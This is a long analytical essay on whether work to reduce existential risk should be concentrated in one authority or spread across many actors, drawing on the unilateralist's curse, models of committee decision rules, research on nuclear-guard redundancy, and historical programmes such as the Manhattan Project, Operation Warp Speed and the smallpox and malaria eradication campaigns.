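Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. In 1859 he imported a dozen or two for hunting and as a reminder of home, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues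 think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

Newer technologies also raise this concern. If twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, one could do it even if the other nineteen decided against it. Gene drives make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, and a single group could release such an organism or publish the method for making one.

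In another of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one mentions it at a conference. These scientists all belong to the same group, so merging organisations wouldn't have helped. More people could reveal a dangerous secret if 500 employees of a single institute know it than if ten people at each of five institutes do. A coordinated actor reduces the danger only if it also limits who can act.

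The curse works in reverse when each actor can block something good. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so a single member that underestimates a good resolution's value can block it. With the model's numbers, five such members would have a 58% chance of blocking a proposal with a true value of +1. Giving every organisation a veto over dangerous research would therefore help stop harmful projects but make it easier to block good ones by mistake.

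### Waiting for others before acting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act or block something alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share evidence and discuss the decision. This takes time, and they may not know who else is in the same position. Sharing the evidence may itself be dangerous. The actors may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

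Actors can also adjust their own estimates without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is often the person who has overestimated the prize most, so they bid less than they think it is worth. In the same way, an actor can work out what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the act's value is above zero, but two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require about 1.

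*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people often treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in any group whose members act separately, however carefully they reason. The objection is fair, since actors who allow for the curse when deciding whether to act avoid much of the loss. But they have to estimate how many others could act, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can often do the calculation.

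The third way is for each actor to follow a group decision even if they still disagree with it. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. Where no suitable law or custom exists, the actors can hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can try to guess how the vote would go and follow that result.

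They could also let one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues use the tallest member as a deliberately arbitrary example. With five actors and the bell-curve errors from before, the rules compare as follows:

| Who decides | Chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it good | 58% | over 99% |
| One chosen member | 16% | 84% |
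| A majority | 3% | 97% |

A single authority, like the chosen member, removes the extra danger of having five actors, but nothing corrects its mistakes. Five independent organisations that keep to a majority vote do better in both columns. The curse is therefore an argument for giving them a decision procedure they will all respect, and not in itself an argument for merging them. A single authority does have the advantage of being able to enforce its decisions.

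Deciding who should vote is also hard. If only those capable of the act can vote, the vote leaves out people who thought it too dangerous and so never learned how to do it. In biosecurity, this could mean that only laboratories willing to do a risky experiment decide whether anyone should. The act may also affect millions of people who couldn't carry it out. And if one of five countries says it will ignore the result, the other four may reasonably object to it voting. Deferring to national laws doesn't help much with international risks, because the most permissive country then decides.

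### Whether acting alone has usually been bad

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle of conformity because many advances came from people who defied the opinion of their time. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If he had followed the principle, he would probably have kept quiet. The paper also points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

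They reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who did harm, and that a vote that included the public as well as people with security clearances might have favoured Ellsberg. They add that past societies may have pressed people so hard to conform that some extra willingness to act alone was beneficial. Modern scientists win prizes for originality, so they may need more restraint than their predecessors did.

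This last reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle harder to apply, because people have to know whether their field already conforms too much. The survey in which leaders of effective altruism organisations reported deferring to their main funder suggests that this sometimes happens. On the other hand, history is a biased guide to existential risk, because it includes dissenters who did great good and others who did limited harm, but if one had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

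Whether researchers should act against the majority view depends largely on whether a mistake could be reversed. A researcher who pursues an unpopular theory of alignment and turns out to be wrong has mostly wasted a few years, so it makes sense to encourage that kind of independence. But a researcher who releases an organism that turns out to be dangerous can't undo the release, so it makes sense to expect researchers to wait for the majority to agree before releasing one.

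### One approval, a majority or all five

Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies and governments. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising evaluators who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, a project can go ahead if any one evaluator accepts it, while in a hierarchy every evaluator has to accept it. A polyarchy therefore approves more good projects, but also more bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which can require any number of votes between one and all.

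The table shows how large these differences can be for five hypothetical evaluators who each approve a good project 60% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. They judge independently in the middle columns. In the last two columns, all five share a single judgement half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same expert.

| Approvals needed | Good projects approved, independent | Bad projects approved, independent | Good projects approved, partly shared judgement | Bad projects approved, partly shared judgement |
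|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99% | 41% | 79% | 25% |
| Two of five | 91% | 8% | 76% | 9% |
| Three of five (majority) | 68% | 0.9% | 64% | 5.4% |
| All five | 8% | 0.001% | 34% | 5.0% |

When evaluators share judgements, each rule loses some of its main advantage. If one approval is enough, somebody is less likely to spot a good project that the others have missed. Majority voting and unanimity lose most of their protection against bad projects. Even if the evaluators shared a judgement only 10% of the time, unanimity would approve about 1% of bad projects, a thousand times more than if they were independent. If they always agreed, every rule would give the same result as a single evaluator, approving 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones.

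Shared judgement makes the first rule safer, because when a group shares one opinion, no member is much more optimistic than the rest. So the lack of varied opinion that worries people in AI safety may slightly reduce the unilateralist's curse while making every kind of joint review less useful.

The best rule depends on how much harm a bad project does compared with the good a good project does. If good and bad projects are equally common and the evaluators are independent, requiring one approval is best only when the harm is less than about a quarter of the good. Requiring two approvals is best when the harm is up to about three times the good, three up to about 43 times, and four up to about 576 times. Above that, all five evaluators should have to approve, and beyond about 7,800 times it would be better to approve nothing.

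Most grants for existential-risk work probably can't do much harm to others, because a bad one mainly wastes money. For these grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's habit of following its most enthusiastic recommender seems sensible. It would be a poor way to decide whether to fund experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, and a funder can use a different rule for those.

More reviews also take more time, which Sah and Stiglitz mention as a drawback of committees. Doing the reviews one at a time saves some of it. If all five evaluators have to agree, reviews of a bad project can stop at the first refusal, which comes after 1.1 evaluations on average. If one approval is enough, a bad project takes 4.1 on average, because reviews continue until someone approves it or all five have refused. An applicant who tries another funder after each rejection benefits from the same process.

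### Whether a single funder is safer

The adviser who would prefer two funders like Coefficient Giving to one twice the size replies that a single dominant funder can also make a harmful decision, and has no peer to dissuade it. He adds that Bostrom and colleagues do not propose giving power to a single decision-maker as a remedy.

He isn't quite right about the remedies, since one of them, letting the tallest member decide, does put a single person in charge, and it reduces the curse in the model. But "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives that rule only as an illustration and prefers others, partly because it leaves the group exposed to one person's errors. His main reply is stronger. In the example with five evaluators, a lone funder approves 10% of bad projects and 60% of good ones, while five funders who each insist on a second opinion together approve 8% of bad projects and 91% of good ones.

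However, comparing notes, as he proposes, is not enough. If each funder hears the others' views but still decides alone, the share of bad projects that get through may be close to the 41% expected when one approval suffices. The funders would have to agree in advance that none will pay for a potentially dangerous project until another has endorsed it. One proposal is that each funder follows its own views on ordinary grants but refuses projects that most of the funders consider harmful.

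A dominant funder can't prevent much harm if applicants can go elsewhere. Suppose a field has five funders of its own and three wealthy outsiders who sometimes support similar work, and each independently has a 10% chance of backing a bad project. The project then has a 57% chance of finding at least one backer. Merging the five into one lowers this to 34%. It would fall to 10% only if the merged funder were the sole source of money.

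The quality of a lone funder's leadership may also vary more. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people can appoint them. An able person at the top can then improve many appointments, and a poor one can presumably worsen them.

More variation in the quality of leadership doesn't necessarily raise the risk of catastrophe. A yearly risk of 1% gives a 90.4% chance of surviving ten years. If good leaders lower the yearly risk to 0.1%, bad leaders raise it to 1.9%, and either is equally likely to be in charge for the whole decade, the average chance of survival is 90.8%. The greater danger is that a bad leader of a centralised body stays in charge longer because nobody outside has the standing to object.

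### When extra guards reduce security

Adding organisations to watch for mistakes could increase the risk of harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan identified three ways in which extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

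The first is a shared cause of failure. An aircraft with a spare engine can keep flying if one stops, but each engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. If an engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.02% chance of a fatal fire (invented figures), the chance of a crash falls from about 1% with one engine to 0.05% with two. With four it rises to 0.08%, because the extra two engines increase the risk of a fatal fire by more than they reduce the risk of every engine stopping. Similarly, each new guard adds a chance that one of the guards is working for the attackers.

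This is a realistic worry. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities in one database. That figure doesn't measure how likely an individual guard is to steal, since a facility may have many guards. But it suggests that a list of threats should include the people who provide protection.

The second problem is shirking. People do a job less carefully when they think someone else will do it too. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, though one crash can't show this.

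The third is overconfidence. Extra protection makes people feel safe enough to take risks that cancel out some of the benefit. Norman compares this to workers who go past a machine's first safety limit because they know there is a second.

Norman adds that people who are good at their jobs can cause security measures to fail. If a locked door slows down their work, they prop it open. Organisations that have to clear every decision with several others may do something similar. A group that needs six signatures to share an urgent outbreak report will probably find a way around the requirement.

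Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltration could make security worse, particularly when the number of guards grew faster than the capacity to supervise them. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which increased infiltration further. Shirking wasted effort and made this worse. Overconfidence didn't reduce security by itself, but Ghaffarzadegan found that it left the facility in a state where a shared failure could easily do serious damage.

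How much this matters depends on numbers nobody had measured. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that Sagan warned that more guards could be harmful but did not prove that they would be. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job.

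| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% of its current level | Each loses 5% of its current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's assumption less plausible than the milder ones, because many facilities use large numbers of guards and the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless. Guards may also become more effective in a larger force, since some at American nuclear power plants said they would probably run away from an attack because they had no chance of winning. Mock attacks could provide some data, though guards are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

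A larger force can also deal better with traitors. It has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with something that could cause a catastrophe. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the defence is in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards matters much less. The same reasoning favours larger organisations for handling dangerous pathogens, since a laboratory with two staff can't always have both present.

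Groups that check other people's work on existential risk may face all three of Sagan's problems. An AI company might release a model sooner because five outside groups are testing it, while each group assumes that the others will catch whatever it misses. Making each group publicly responsible for a different danger would reduce this shirking. Adding a group that only reads reports is much safer than adding a laboratory that keeps samples of the pathogen it studies, because the laboratory's own failure could start the catastrophe.

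### The best effort, the sum and the weakest link

Whether another organisation helps depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists usually assumed everyone's contributions to a shared benefit add up. But under what he called the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest does. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, later applied similar categories to global problems.

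| What safety depends on | Example | Main danger with independent actors | Arrangement it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Everyone leaves it to someone else | One well-funded actor, or a few if nobody knows which method will work |
| The sum of efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Many do too little | Many actors under shared targets |
| The weakest effort | Containing a dangerous pathogen | One careless actor is enough | Binding rules and inspections for all, and few sites |

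Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission. If four countries each build a quarter of a spacecraft, they achieve nothing unless someone assembles the parts. If each builds a whole spacecraft, the money spent on three of them may be wasted. This favours a single programme with enough resources, although a second programme with a different design is a useful backup when the first might fail. A coordinated actor can also prevent every country from leaving the mission to the others when any of them could carry it out.

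*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people tended to leave the work to others most often under the best-shot rule and least often under the weakest-link rule. This makes sense because someone who contributes nothing under the weakest-link rule ruins the result for everybody, including themselves. But the players chose in turn and could react to each other, which governments and charities can't always do.

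Avoiding a tonne of emissions helps equally whichever country does it. The number of organisations matters less than their total effort, so Ostrom's arrangement of many centres under shared rules suits this class of problem well.

Containing a pathogen is different because a single leak can harm everyone. If nine laboratories each have a 99.9% chance of avoiding a leak and a tenth has a 90% chance, the chance that none leaks is about 89%. Making the nine perfect would raise this only to 90%, while improving the tenth to 99% would raise it to 98%. Independent funders who each support their favourite laboratory may never pay for the one that most needs help, especially if it is badly run. A single authority or a common inspectorate can direct money to that laboratory or close it. Smallpox eradication posed a similar problem, since the disease could return from any country where it survived.

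Well-intentioned organisations still need to coordinate in these cases. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, model a weakest-link problem in which each participant knows only its own costs. Participants who start in identical positions can still settle on any of several levels of effort, and even the best of these is inefficient. If a laboratory expects the others to be careless, it has little reason to spend more on its own safety.

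The unilateralist's curse fits the same scheme. Keeping a dangerous discovery secret is a weakest-link task, since everybody who knows it has to stay silent. Finding a cure is usually closer to a best-shot task, where one success is enough. Having more organisations can therefore help in finding a cure but make a dangerous discovery harder to keep secret.

### Risks that fit more than one class

Few real cases fit a single class perfectly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes, with "weaker link" and "better shot" cases in between. A leak from the worst laboratory does less harm if others can detect it and contain the outbreak, so their efforts also affect the outcome. Likewise, a country with a weaker space programme can help deflect an asteroid by tracking it.

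The class of problem depends on the defence as well as the risk. Cutting emissions depends on the sum of efforts, but a single country could cool the planet with sulphate particles, which creates the unilateralist's curse again. An asteroid defence could become dangerous too, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle push one towards it. Safety would then depend on limiting the number of such spacecraft as well as on building them. The debate over how many projects should build advanced AI involves a similar difficulty, because each project might find a way to make AI safe but might also cause a disaster.

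A laboratory that develops vaccines can belong to two classes at once. Suppose a deadly pathogen has a 50% chance of emerging naturally, and each laboratory has a 20% chance of finding a vaccine in time and a 1% chance of leaking something just as deadly that no vaccine would stop. With one laboratory, the chance of a catastrophe is 41%. It falls to 20% with five laboratories and 14% with eleven, then rises to 19% with twenty, because by then each extra laboratory adds more risk of a leak than it removes by trying to find a vaccine.

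Separating vaccine design from dangerous laboratory work helps much more than choosing the right number of laboratories. If twenty independent teams design vaccines but send all dangerous work to two shared facilities, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 4.5%, even if each facility is twice as likely to leak as an ordinary laboratory because it is busier. This depends on the teams being able to do most of their research without the live pathogen, and on nobody opening a third facility to avoid long waits at the other two.

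## What past large efforts show

Governments have organised several large efforts in which many teams did the work and one body provided money, rules or facilities. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, Operation Warp Speed paid for Covid-19 vaccines in the United States, and a World Health Organization (WHO) programme eradicated smallpox. All three succeeded, while WHO's earlier attempt to eradicate malaria failed. We can compare these efforts by who chose the approaches, how many ran at once, who did the work, how weak approaches were dropped, what the teams shared and how much each effort cost.

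### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army from 1942, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Universities and companies such as DuPont did much of the other work. The project's task was to produce a material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction and to design a bomb around it.

An atomic bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium, discovered in 1941, had to come from nuclear reactors, which nobody had yet built. In October 1942 Groves asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him the error was a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand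 guests.

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the Manhattan Project's leaders ran several approaches at once. Scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium. The leaders soon concentrated on two, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, and pursued plutonium at the same time. Groves's rule was that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

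Los Alamos also worked on more than one kind of bomb. Most of the effort went into a gun that fired one piece of material into another. A small group studied implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

By the spring of 1944, neither of the Manhattan Project's processes for enriching uranium was working well enough. Then the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle instead of exploding. The project had too little enriched uranium for the uranium bomb it had designed, and it had no working design for a plutonium bomb.

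Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He stopped work on the plutonium gun but, for the next month, kept the people and equipment needed to restart it, in case the measurements were wrong.

The Manhattan Project solved its uranium problem by combining separation methods, including one it had rejected early on as less promising. Philip Abelson had been developing that method, thermal diffusion, for the navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only for a first, slight enrichment, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 the project had settled on passing uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

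A simplified example shows why using the three processes in a row could work better than choosing one. Suppose each can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium eightfold in the time available. Any one of them alone would produce uranium that is about 5% uranium-235, which is useless for a bomb, while all three in a row would reach about 79%.

Lenfle argues that managers of parallel projects can combine approaches, add new ones or move people between them, but that most writing on such projects overlooks this because it assumes managers have to choose between approaches. He considers powerful central management essential, because someone has to understand all the approaches and have the authority to rearrange them. Combining was also unusually easy here, because every process produced the same substance and could pass it to the next.

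This is good evidence for a single authority when approaches might be combined. But the Manhattan Project also benefited from an independent team that its own leaders would not have funded. If the navy had shared their low opinion of thermal diffusion and stopped Abelson's work, Groves would have had no plant to copy.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Officials picked the vaccines but left companies to develop and make them. The programme's chief operating officer told the Senate that the plan was to back two vaccines from each of four technologies (Perna, 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). The programme could then continue if one company or a whole technology failed.

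Operation Warp Speed eventually backed six vaccines that used three technologies. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, a viral vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to deliver such instructions, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. The table shows the vaccines' status in January 2021, taken from GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, and adds what happened later.

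| Developer | Technology | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | In final trials in January 2021, authorised in February |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | In final trials in January 2021, never authorised, though many other countries used it |
| Novavax | Protein | In final trials in January 2021, authorised in July 2022 |
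| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Not yet in final trials in January 2021, never authorised |

Of the three technologies, only protein vaccines had a record of licensed use. A programme that insisted on a proven technology would have backed only the two vaccines that came last. The results also clustered by technology, with both mRNA vaccines first, as we would expect if vaccines of one type tend to succeed or fail together. Six vaccines are too few to measure how strong that tendency is.

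Officials helped all six developers prepare for final trials of 30,000 to 50,000 people, so they didn't have to guess which vaccine would succeed. Regulators judged the results. The companies agreed to measure the same outcomes and share data, which let anyone compare the vaccines fairly. The companies still competed, and each kept its own staff and methods.

The government saved time by paying companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020, and by February 2021 it had awarded more than $31 billion in contracts that included treatments as well as vaccines. Production was still slower than planned. By the end of January, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what the two companies with authorised vaccines were due to supply by the end of March.

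Pfizer received less support from the programme than the other companies did. According to *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), the programme agreed to buy Pfizer's doses but did not pay for its factories in advance. Pfizer, one of the two fastest companies, therefore built its capacity at its own risk, although having a guaranteed buyer made that risk easier to accept.

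### How many vaccines to back

During 2020 Ahuja and colleagues advised on how many vaccines a country should pay for before the trials ended. In their model, a vaccine succeeds only if it passes four hurdles:

1. A vaccine against the virus is possible at all (90%).
2. The technology works (80% for viral vectors and proteins, 60% for mRNA, 40% for DNA).
3. The particular version of that technology works (80%).
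4. The individual vaccine works, and its maker can produce enough of it (50% if it is already in final trials, 14% if nobody has yet tested it on people).

The model represents correlated failure through shared hurdles. All vaccines share the first, those using the same technology share the second, and those using the same version share the third. A viral vector vaccine in final trials has a 29% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), and an mRNA vaccine has a 22% chance.

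Suppose a country has already bought one viral vector vaccine. Adding a second of the same version raises the chance that at least one works from 29% to 43.2%. Adding an mRNA vaccine instead raises it to 43.5%, even though the mRNA vaccine is less likely to work on its own. If the country already has two viral vector vaccines of the same version, a third brings the chance to 50%, while an mRNA vaccine brings it to 54%. If the country buys only viral vector vaccines of that version, the chance can't exceed 58% however many it buys, because they all share the first three hurdles.

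The best vaccine portfolio for the United States was much larger than the one Operation Warp Speed chose. The main estimate assumes that early investment makes vaccines available three months sooner and that the capacity to make one course a year costs $10.

| Assumption | Vaccines to back | Capacity to buy (million courses a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 462 |
| Half the budget | 18 | 231 |
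| Vaccines of the same version fail together more often | 30 | 407 |
| Early investment saves six months | 30 | 476 |
| Capacity costs four times as much | 12 | 187 |

The country would buy enough capacity to vaccinate more than its whole population in a month because most of it would go to vaccines that failed. All this capacity would cost about $55 billion. On average, successful vaccines would provide only 98 million courses a month. If the vaccines' chances of success are more strongly correlated, it is best to fund more vaccines, because the buyer has to spread its money over more versions and technologies.

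These numbers are far above three or four, the point after which RAND economists had expected the benefit of parallel attempts to fall quickly. Part of the reason is that the air force needs only one working fighter design, while each extra vaccine that works adds factories and gets people vaccinated sooner. Each month of the pandemic was also extremely expensive. In most existential-risk work, a second solution to the same problem probably adds less than a second successful vaccine did.

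With half the money, the United States would still get 84% of the benefit. The best number of approaches for Chile was 12, while low-income countries did best with one or two of those most likely to work. A field with little money should therefore probably back fewer approaches than a rich one, even if both face the same uncertainty.

The probabilities were rough guesses, and Ahuja and colleagues later thought them somewhat pessimistic. By January 2021, only one vaccine with substantial funding had definitely failed. Australia had agreed to pay $1 billion for 51 million doses of it, but people who received it could wrongly test positive for HIV. The large portfolio was therefore less necessary as insurance than expected, but its factories would still have been valuable. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that buying the recommended capacity would have let the United States finish vaccinating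 in March 2021 instead of July, with a benefit of $167 billion.

### Smallpox

In 1959, WHO's member states decided to eradicate smallpox, but they made little progress until 1966, when they allocated $2.4 million to a stronger programme, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*. WHO set the strategy, and national governments ran most of the campaigns. The United States paid for a campaign in West and Central Africa, which its Centers for Disease Control carried out.

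The central plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in each country. This worked in some places but failed in others. A 1969 survey in Central Java found that over 95% of its 23 million people had been vaccinated, but it still had more than 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among those the campaign had missed, who could have numbered more than a million. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, WHO's experts responded by telling countries to aim for 100%. Vaccinators then raised their totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren.

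The alternative to vaccinating everyone was surveillance and containment, which meant finding each smallpox outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it. William Foege, working in eastern Nigeria, found that this stopped the disease much more efficiently. The campaign in West and Central Africa changed its strategy a year and a half after it began. It had five years to end transmission in 20 countries, and *Confronting emerging infections* (Foege, 1998) reports that it finished on time and under budget. Foege also admits that nobody knew how to eradicate smallpox when the effort began.

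Headquarters' 1966 strategy already included elements of containment, with weekly reports of cases and plans to vaccinate patients' contacts and neighbours. The English town of Leicester had relied on prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine since 1877 (Sharma, Sharma and Singh 2024, *Etymologia*). Field work in Nigeria provided evidence that containment, a supporting part of the plan, could replace most of the main part.

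Headquarters then had to accept that evidence. D. A. Henderson, who directed the global programme, adopted the strategy and promoted it elsewhere. According to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, he also sent money and supplies straight to countries when a WHO regional office was too slow, and let the official letters follow. A central programme was useful because smallpox was a weakest-link problem, in which one country's failure could undo the success of others. The programme also spread shared tools, such as freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a forked needle that almost anyone could learn to use in minutes.

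### The malaria programme that failed

WHO's malaria programme, which ran from 1955 to 1969, relied almost entirely on spraying the inside walls of houses with insecticide, usually DDT. Early trials had gone very well, but mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant by 1951, so supporters wanted to eradicate malaria before DDT stopped working. Resistance was a reasonable argument for moving quickly, but it was also a reason not to rely so heavily on DDT.

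The programme dropped other measures, such as draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first considered even antimalarial drugs unnecessary. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, describe how its planners assumed they already knew all they needed to. They saw no need for further research and tried to prevent local departures from the plan. They regarded experienced malaria specialists as a nuisance if they kept adapting the plan, so WHO trained new people to run the campaigns.

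The malaria eradication programme took years to change its strategy in response to problems. Officials recognised "problem areas" only in the mid-1960s, after they confirmed that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide. Sri Lanka, once a model for training, suffered a large epidemic in 1968 and 1969 after its surveillance system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures. According to *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication*, the programme had made no arrangements for evaluating or updating its design.

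WHO had no formal power to impose this plan. Its members had rejected a draft that made it the directing authority, and had instead asked it only to advise and coordinate. But countries could get international money only if they accepted WHO's goal and methods, and this condition led them to follow the plan. The United States provided over 85% of WHO's special malaria fund and stopped contributing in 1963, which left WHO much less able to help.

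Although the programme failed overall, it had considerable success in 25 countries. India's malaria cases fell from 75 million to a few thousand within a few years, though the disease later returned there in severe epidemics. Besides reliance on one method, *The Global Health System* mentions tired donors, local resistance to the measures, and the difficulty of eliminating mosquitoes in many environments as reasons for the failure.

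The same organisation began the smallpox and malaria programmes with one main method each, and only the smallpox programme changed course. The comparison is imperfect because smallpox was an easier target. It infected only people, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and a good vaccine existed. A more flexible malaria programme would probably have lost less of what it gained, but might still not have eradicated the disease.

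### One actor, many, or a common funder

The table compares the four efforts.

| | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the approaches | Project leaders | Government officials | WHO, then field teams tested a change | WHO experts |
| How many at once | Two materials, two main bomb designs, up to three uranium processes | Six vaccines, three technologies | Mainly mass vaccination, then containment | One main method |
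| Who did the work | Government laboratories, universities and companies | Competing companies | National campaigns, with foreign help | National campaigns |
| How weak approaches ended | Leaders moved staff or combined methods | Trials and regulators decided | Programme switched after field results | Method continued for years despite problems |
| What the teams shared | Staff, materials and results | Trial measures, data and help with supplies | Vaccine, tools and case reports | Guidelines, training and insecticide |
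| Cost | Almost unlimited wartime resources | About $13 billion for vaccines by the end of 2020 | $2.4 million from WHO in 1966, plus national and donor spending | Mostly American money in WHO's special fund until 1963 |

All four efforts had a central body. None left independent organisations to choose their own goals and approaches, or relied on a single organisation to do everything. Since the malaria programme failed, having a central body can't explain why the other three succeeded. How the central body used its power seems more important. The three successful programmes could change course when results were disappointing, while the malaria programme treated disagreement as indiscipline.

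The successful programmes also depended on ideas from outside their central plans. Thermal diffusion came from the navy, the evidence for containment came from Nigeria, and companies had worked on mRNA before Warp Speed. A single authority controlling all research from the start might have stopped some of this work. But these ideas had so much effect because a central body could adopt and fund them on a large scale.

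The centre needed more authority when the teams' work had to fit together. Oppenheimer could turn a whole laboratory towards implosion in two weeks, which would have been very hard with separate institutes that each had their own grant. Warp Speed did not need to move scientists from Pfizer to Moderna, because either vaccine could succeed without the other. When teams are developing separate alternatives that can be tested in the same way, a common funder with independent teams looks better than a single organisation, because it keeps several methods in development and still allows a fair comparison.

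That doesn't mean there should be only one funder. Britain and other countries also paid for vaccines in 2020, and Australia took a risk on one that Warp Speed had not backed. Ahuja and colleagues point out that countries can get a varied portfolio without central purchasing by buying from each other's companies. If the only funder had been as certain about one technology as WHO's malaria experts were about DDT, competition between companies would have done little to correct that funder.

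### Choosing cases by their success

These examples are famous largely because they succeeded, which makes them weak evidence about what causes success. Suppose there have been 100 large efforts, 90 with a strong central authority and 10 without, and 20% of each group succeeded. Then 18 of the 20 successes had a strong central authority. Three successes picked at random would have a 72% chance of all having one, even though it made no difference. To learn whether it helps, we would need to know how often similar efforts without one succeeded. Including one well-documented failure, the malaria programme, doesn't solve this problem, especially since it was chosen because it relied on too few approaches.

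Calling a past programme successful means only that it achieved its own goal. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb, and nuclear war is now one of the existential risks people are trying to reduce. The project's effectiveness is no evidence that a similarly organised authority would choose a safe goal.

All three successful efforts had clear tests of whether their methods worked. The Manhattan Project exploded an implosion bomb in the desert before using the design in war, vaccine trials compared infections in large groups of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and smallpox teams could count cases until there were none. Much work on existential risk has no such test, so an authority that funds several methods may not know which to expand and which to stop.

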